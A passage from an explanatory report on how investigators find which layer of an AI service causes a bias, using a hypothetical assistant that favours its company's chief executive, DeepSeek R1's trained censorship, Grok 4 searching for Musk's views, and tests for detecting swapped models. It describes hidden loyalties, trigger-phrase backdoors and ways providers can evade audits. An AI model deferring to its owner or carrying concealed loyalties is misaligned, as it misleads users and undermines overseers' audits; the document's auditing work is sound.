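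Under the guidance, every seller must provide an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, instructions for users and a way to report outputs that break the rules. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and any changes by a reseller. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable, so they will seldom receive the model itself for testing.

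An agency that asked for Larkfield's system prompt would learn what it said at the time of purchase. A footnote in OMB's memorandum says agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a seller adds new features or components, but it does not mention edits to existing prompts. The memorandum also does not tell sellers how long to keep old versions. It does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

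## Can investigators tell which layer caused the behaviour?

If the director complains while Larkfield still has the log of her conversation and the prompt, settings and weights that applied that day, an investigator can rerun her question and change one part of the service at a time. If changing a part stops the advice from favouring the chief executive, that part helped cause the bias. Outsiders can seldom do this, because they usually have only the answer.

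### The order of the tests

Investigators start with the prompts, routing and filters, which engineers can switch off in minutes. They test the weights last, because they can learn little from comparing two models whose prompts also differ.

| Step | Who can run it | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay the logged request | Serving engineers; the director can only ask again from her own account | If the bias returns, the saved set-up still contains its cause |
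| 2. Remove the system prompt or swap in a neutral one | Product engineers; outside developers control only the text they add | If the bias weakens, the prompt helped cause it |
| 3. Turn off retrieval | Search staff; users, if the app has a switch | If the bias weakens, the articles or their ranking helped cause it |
| 4. Bypass the router and filters | Serving and safeguards staff | If the answers change, another model wrote the original or a filter removed the alternatives |
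| 5. Compute the hash of the served weights and adapters | Serving and security staff, or an auditor they admit | A mismatch means the service runs weights that nobody approved |
| 6. Put the request to an earlier checkpoint | Training staff, or an auditor with the weights | If the earlier model lacks the bias, later training probably introduced it |

One replay is not enough, because the same request can produce different answers. The software normally picks each word partly at random, using the model's score z for every candidate word:

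P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and a higher value gives unlikely words a better chance. The scores also vary between identical requests because a server handles several users' requests together, each slightly affecting the others, and successive requests may run on different hardware (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

Investigators have to count how often the behaviour appears in replays with and without the original prompt. Suppose the assistant recommends keeping the chief executive in 80 of 100 replays with the prompt and in 40 of 100 without it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 6 points, so a gap of 40 points is very unlikely to be chance. With only ten replays of each, the standard error would be 20 points, and the same gap would be much less convincing.

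Changing one part at a time can still mislead her. If someone had trained the model to react to a phrase in the prompt, removing the phrase would end the bias, and she might wrongly clear the weights. She can check by running both prompts on both checkpoints. These invented figures show what she would see in that case:

| Recommends keeping him | Earlier checkpoint | Current checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
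| Neutral prompt | 40% | 42% |
| Prompt in use that day | 41% | 80% |

Neither the prompt nor the new training has much effect alone, but together they double the rate.

### DeepSeek in the app and on other people's computers

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, runs its R1 model in its own app and has also published the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore run R1 without DeepSeek's prompts, router or filters, which combines steps 2 to 4. R1 often refuses to answer questions about Chinese politics or repeats the government's position, so researchers could trace a real behaviour.

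DeepSeek's censorship comes partly from its app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor questions and answers, and interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Wired found censorship in the training as well as the app, according to a TechCrunch article reposted in Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally*. Some people had assumed that the censorship would disappear once they ran the model themselves.

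*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied the censorship trained into R1. The team gathered questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and dropped any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. They kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. In 97.3 per cent of these cases R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. Because the team kept only censored questions, this set can't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics and more than 90 per cent of them on 86.

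The team then used Microsoft's Azure service to put the 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training. V3 gave stock answers to 12.92 per cent and refused 0.48 per cent. DeepSeek's app filters cannot explain those answers, because the questions never went through the app. The contrast with R1 is exaggerated, though, because the team chose the questions based on how R1 reacted to them.

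Changing the weights also changed the behaviour. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked it the same 10,030 questions and found none of the censorship patterns in its answers.

An investigator who has the weights can also look for the cause inside the model, as part of step 6. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a tool that learns a shared list of features for two models and shows which features belong to only one of them. The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1, and another in Alibaba's Qwen3. They then built a test with 30 neutral questions to measure how the feature affected answers. At Larkfield, such a comparison could reveal a feature tied to the chief executive. The investigator would still have to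 show that the feature was more than knowledge of who he is.

### Refusals that depend on the route

A 2026 test of another Chinese model shows how easily an outsider can blame the wrong layer. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own interface refused 20 questions to its Kimi K2.6 model, labelling them "high risk". When Spörer sent the identical requests through an intermediary, which he says used the same Moonshot servers, the model answered all 20. The refusals therefore came from the route, and a test through the intermediary alone would have missed them.

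The triggers were often in the retrieved text. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, on matters such as revenue growth. The company's report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek's interface returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Six of Kimi's refusals concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. An investigator who replayed only the user's question, without the retrieved text, might never reproduce a refusal triggered by that text.

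An error code strongly suggests that software intervened, but it may explain only part of a pattern. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how readily models wrote material supporting various claims. Compliance by Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, fell by 64 points when the claims were critical of China, and Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts. If the benchmark counted each block as non-compliance, the blocks explain at most 27.5 of the 64 points. The rest would have come from the model or from a filter that returns ordinary text. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes on sensitive prompts about Taiwan, but the study used only cloud services and could not fully separate the layers.

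Comparing models can help when investigators cannot inspect them directly. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in whether the activity concerned China or a foreign or fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused the China version substantially more often. The study could not determine which layer caused this gap, but a filter on the companies' own services is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap also appeared among models with published weights.

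Larkfield keeps its weights private, so the director could not do what Naseh and colleagues did. A filter designed to protect the chief executive could also return a polite paragraph instead of an error code, and the director would have no sign that it came from the filter rather than the model.

### Why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views

Outsiders had no copy of Grok 4's weights in July 2025, but they could read some of its reasoning. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the model which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and requested a one-word answer. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* quotes Grok's explanation that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for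 Musk's views* reports similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

The visible system prompt contained no order to consult Musk. *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, a forum thread, quotes a passage instructing the model to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial subjects. One commenter wondered whether Grok sometimes took this to include its owner.

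xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When someone asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. xAI said it had adjusted the prompts. Two days earlier, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), a revised prompt had already said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI therefore seems to have thought that the weights were at least partly responsible.

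Public evidence showed that the searches happened, because several people reproduced them, though not every time. LPCentre (2025) notes that results varied between users, some of whom reported that Grok chose "Palestine". The evidence could not show that users had seen every instruction the model received. The Journal quotes Tim Kellogg, an AI specialist, as saying that changes to system prompts had caused earlier strange behaviour of this kind. A prompt edit reduced the searches, but this did not prove that the old prompt had caused them. An instruction can suppress a habit that comes from training, as OpenAI's temporary fix for GPT-4o's flattery did.

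Intent was harder to establish, because nobody outside xAI could see whether its training had rewarded deference to Musk or the habit had emerged on its own. LPCentre reports that Willison thought there was a good chance the deference was unintended.

xAI could have tested its own explanation by telling Grok 4 that another company had made it. If the model then searched for that company's leader, it was deferring to whoever it believed its maker to be. If it still searched for Musk, training had probably attached the habit to him in particular. GPT-4o's preferences had followed its assigned identity in the experiments by Lehr and colleagues, so the first outcome is plausible. Outside developers could have tried a version of this through xAI's programming interface, but the app's prompt and search tools might have differed.

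Through outside monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues detected that the grok-4 service for developers changed at some point between July and October 2025. The change is consistent with a repaired model, but their method does not distinguish a model update from a change to the servers.

### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

Step 5 requires access to the company's files. The nearest equivalent for outsiders is a statistical test of whether a service still behaves like a known model. Researchers developed most of these tests to catch resellers who charge for one model and serve a cheaper one.

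Irena Gao and colleagues introduced model equality testing in 2024. The auditor collects one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy, then measures whether answers resemble each other as much across the two sets as within each set:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are answers from the service, y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, and k measures how much two answers have the same words in the same places. Two identical models give a result near zero. The test usually uses 25 prompts and compares answers that are 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

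A provider can weaken such a test by substituting the other model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with a test that sends prompts resembling ordinary traffic and ranks each answer among many from a local copy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based only on outputs withstood some evasive tactics but not others. Log probabilities, the model's scores for possible next words, gave stronger guarantees where services revealed them.

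Honest providers also alter a model's answers by choosing different temperatures or default prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accounts for this. It uses the claimed model's weights to score how unlikely each answer is, adjusts for a shift in the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. When a provider substituted another model for a tenth of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In the team's own comparison, adapted versions of the two earlier tests detected none of these substitutions.

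The method worked poorly when the substitute closely resembled the original. On long answers, it detected one provider's copy of the previous release of the same model at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests. In 79 to 99 per cent of audits, it also flagged a service that added its own system prompt. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a positive result whether someone swapped the model or only instructed it differently, which is what the Larkfield investigator wants to know.

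A test also has to include questions that trigger the behaviour. Suppose Larkfield's router sent only questions about the chief executive to a second model, and such questions made up one request in 10,000. An audit with 200 ordinary prompts would have about a 2% chance of including one. If all 200 prompts concerned him, the second model would answer every one and the auditor would have much more evidence, but would still need Larkfield's weights.

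Investigators can test whether a service has changed without access to its weights, as long as they have a baseline from before the change. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly divided between two first words at the lowest temperature, because even a tiny change to the model can shift that balance. They collect 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt, or 15 in all.

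The test's AUC (the chance that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.9 overall on nine small models, and 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. On 53 live services over 23 days, the test found eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI had publicly announced one of them, in which it redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

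The 2025 method that flagged grok-4 uses log probabilities instead, and needs only a one-letter prompt. It found 37 suspected changes across 189 services in just over four months. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. The method was less sensitive to adapters, because an adapter changed the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning did over the same number of training steps. An adapter strong enough to change advice about Larkfield's chief executive might be easier to detect than the very light ones tested, but only from an account for which the service loaded it.

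A model's word scores could help investigators narrow down what changed. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that the complete list of these scores carries a signature of the model's final layer. If the scores change but the signature stays the same, the provider has kept that layer and altered something else. The cause could still be the hidden prompt or the earlier layers, and the test works only if the provider exposes enough of the scores.

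### When a model barely reacts to its instructions

Step 2 can also produce an informative failure. If changing the prompt hardly changes the answers, training may have shifted the model's obedience.

The investigator can measure the model's reaction by comparing how often it recommends keeping an executive under two opposite instructions:

S = P(keep, told to favour continuity) − P(keep, told to favour change)

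Suppose the rates for executives at other companies are 85 and 25 per cent, so S is 60 points. With the same accounts, the rates for Larkfield's own chief executive are 88 and 75 per cent, so S is 13 points. The instructions affect advice about him much less than advice about the others, which is a reason to compare checkpoints and examine the training data.

It would not prove a secret loyalty, because models sometimes simply follow instructions badly, as GPT-5.1 did in the sponsored-flight experiments.

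A normal score would not rule out the model as the cause either. Larkfield's assistant might follow both instructions in the test and favour the chief executive only when the user appeared to be a director, a detail the investigator had left out of her prompts.
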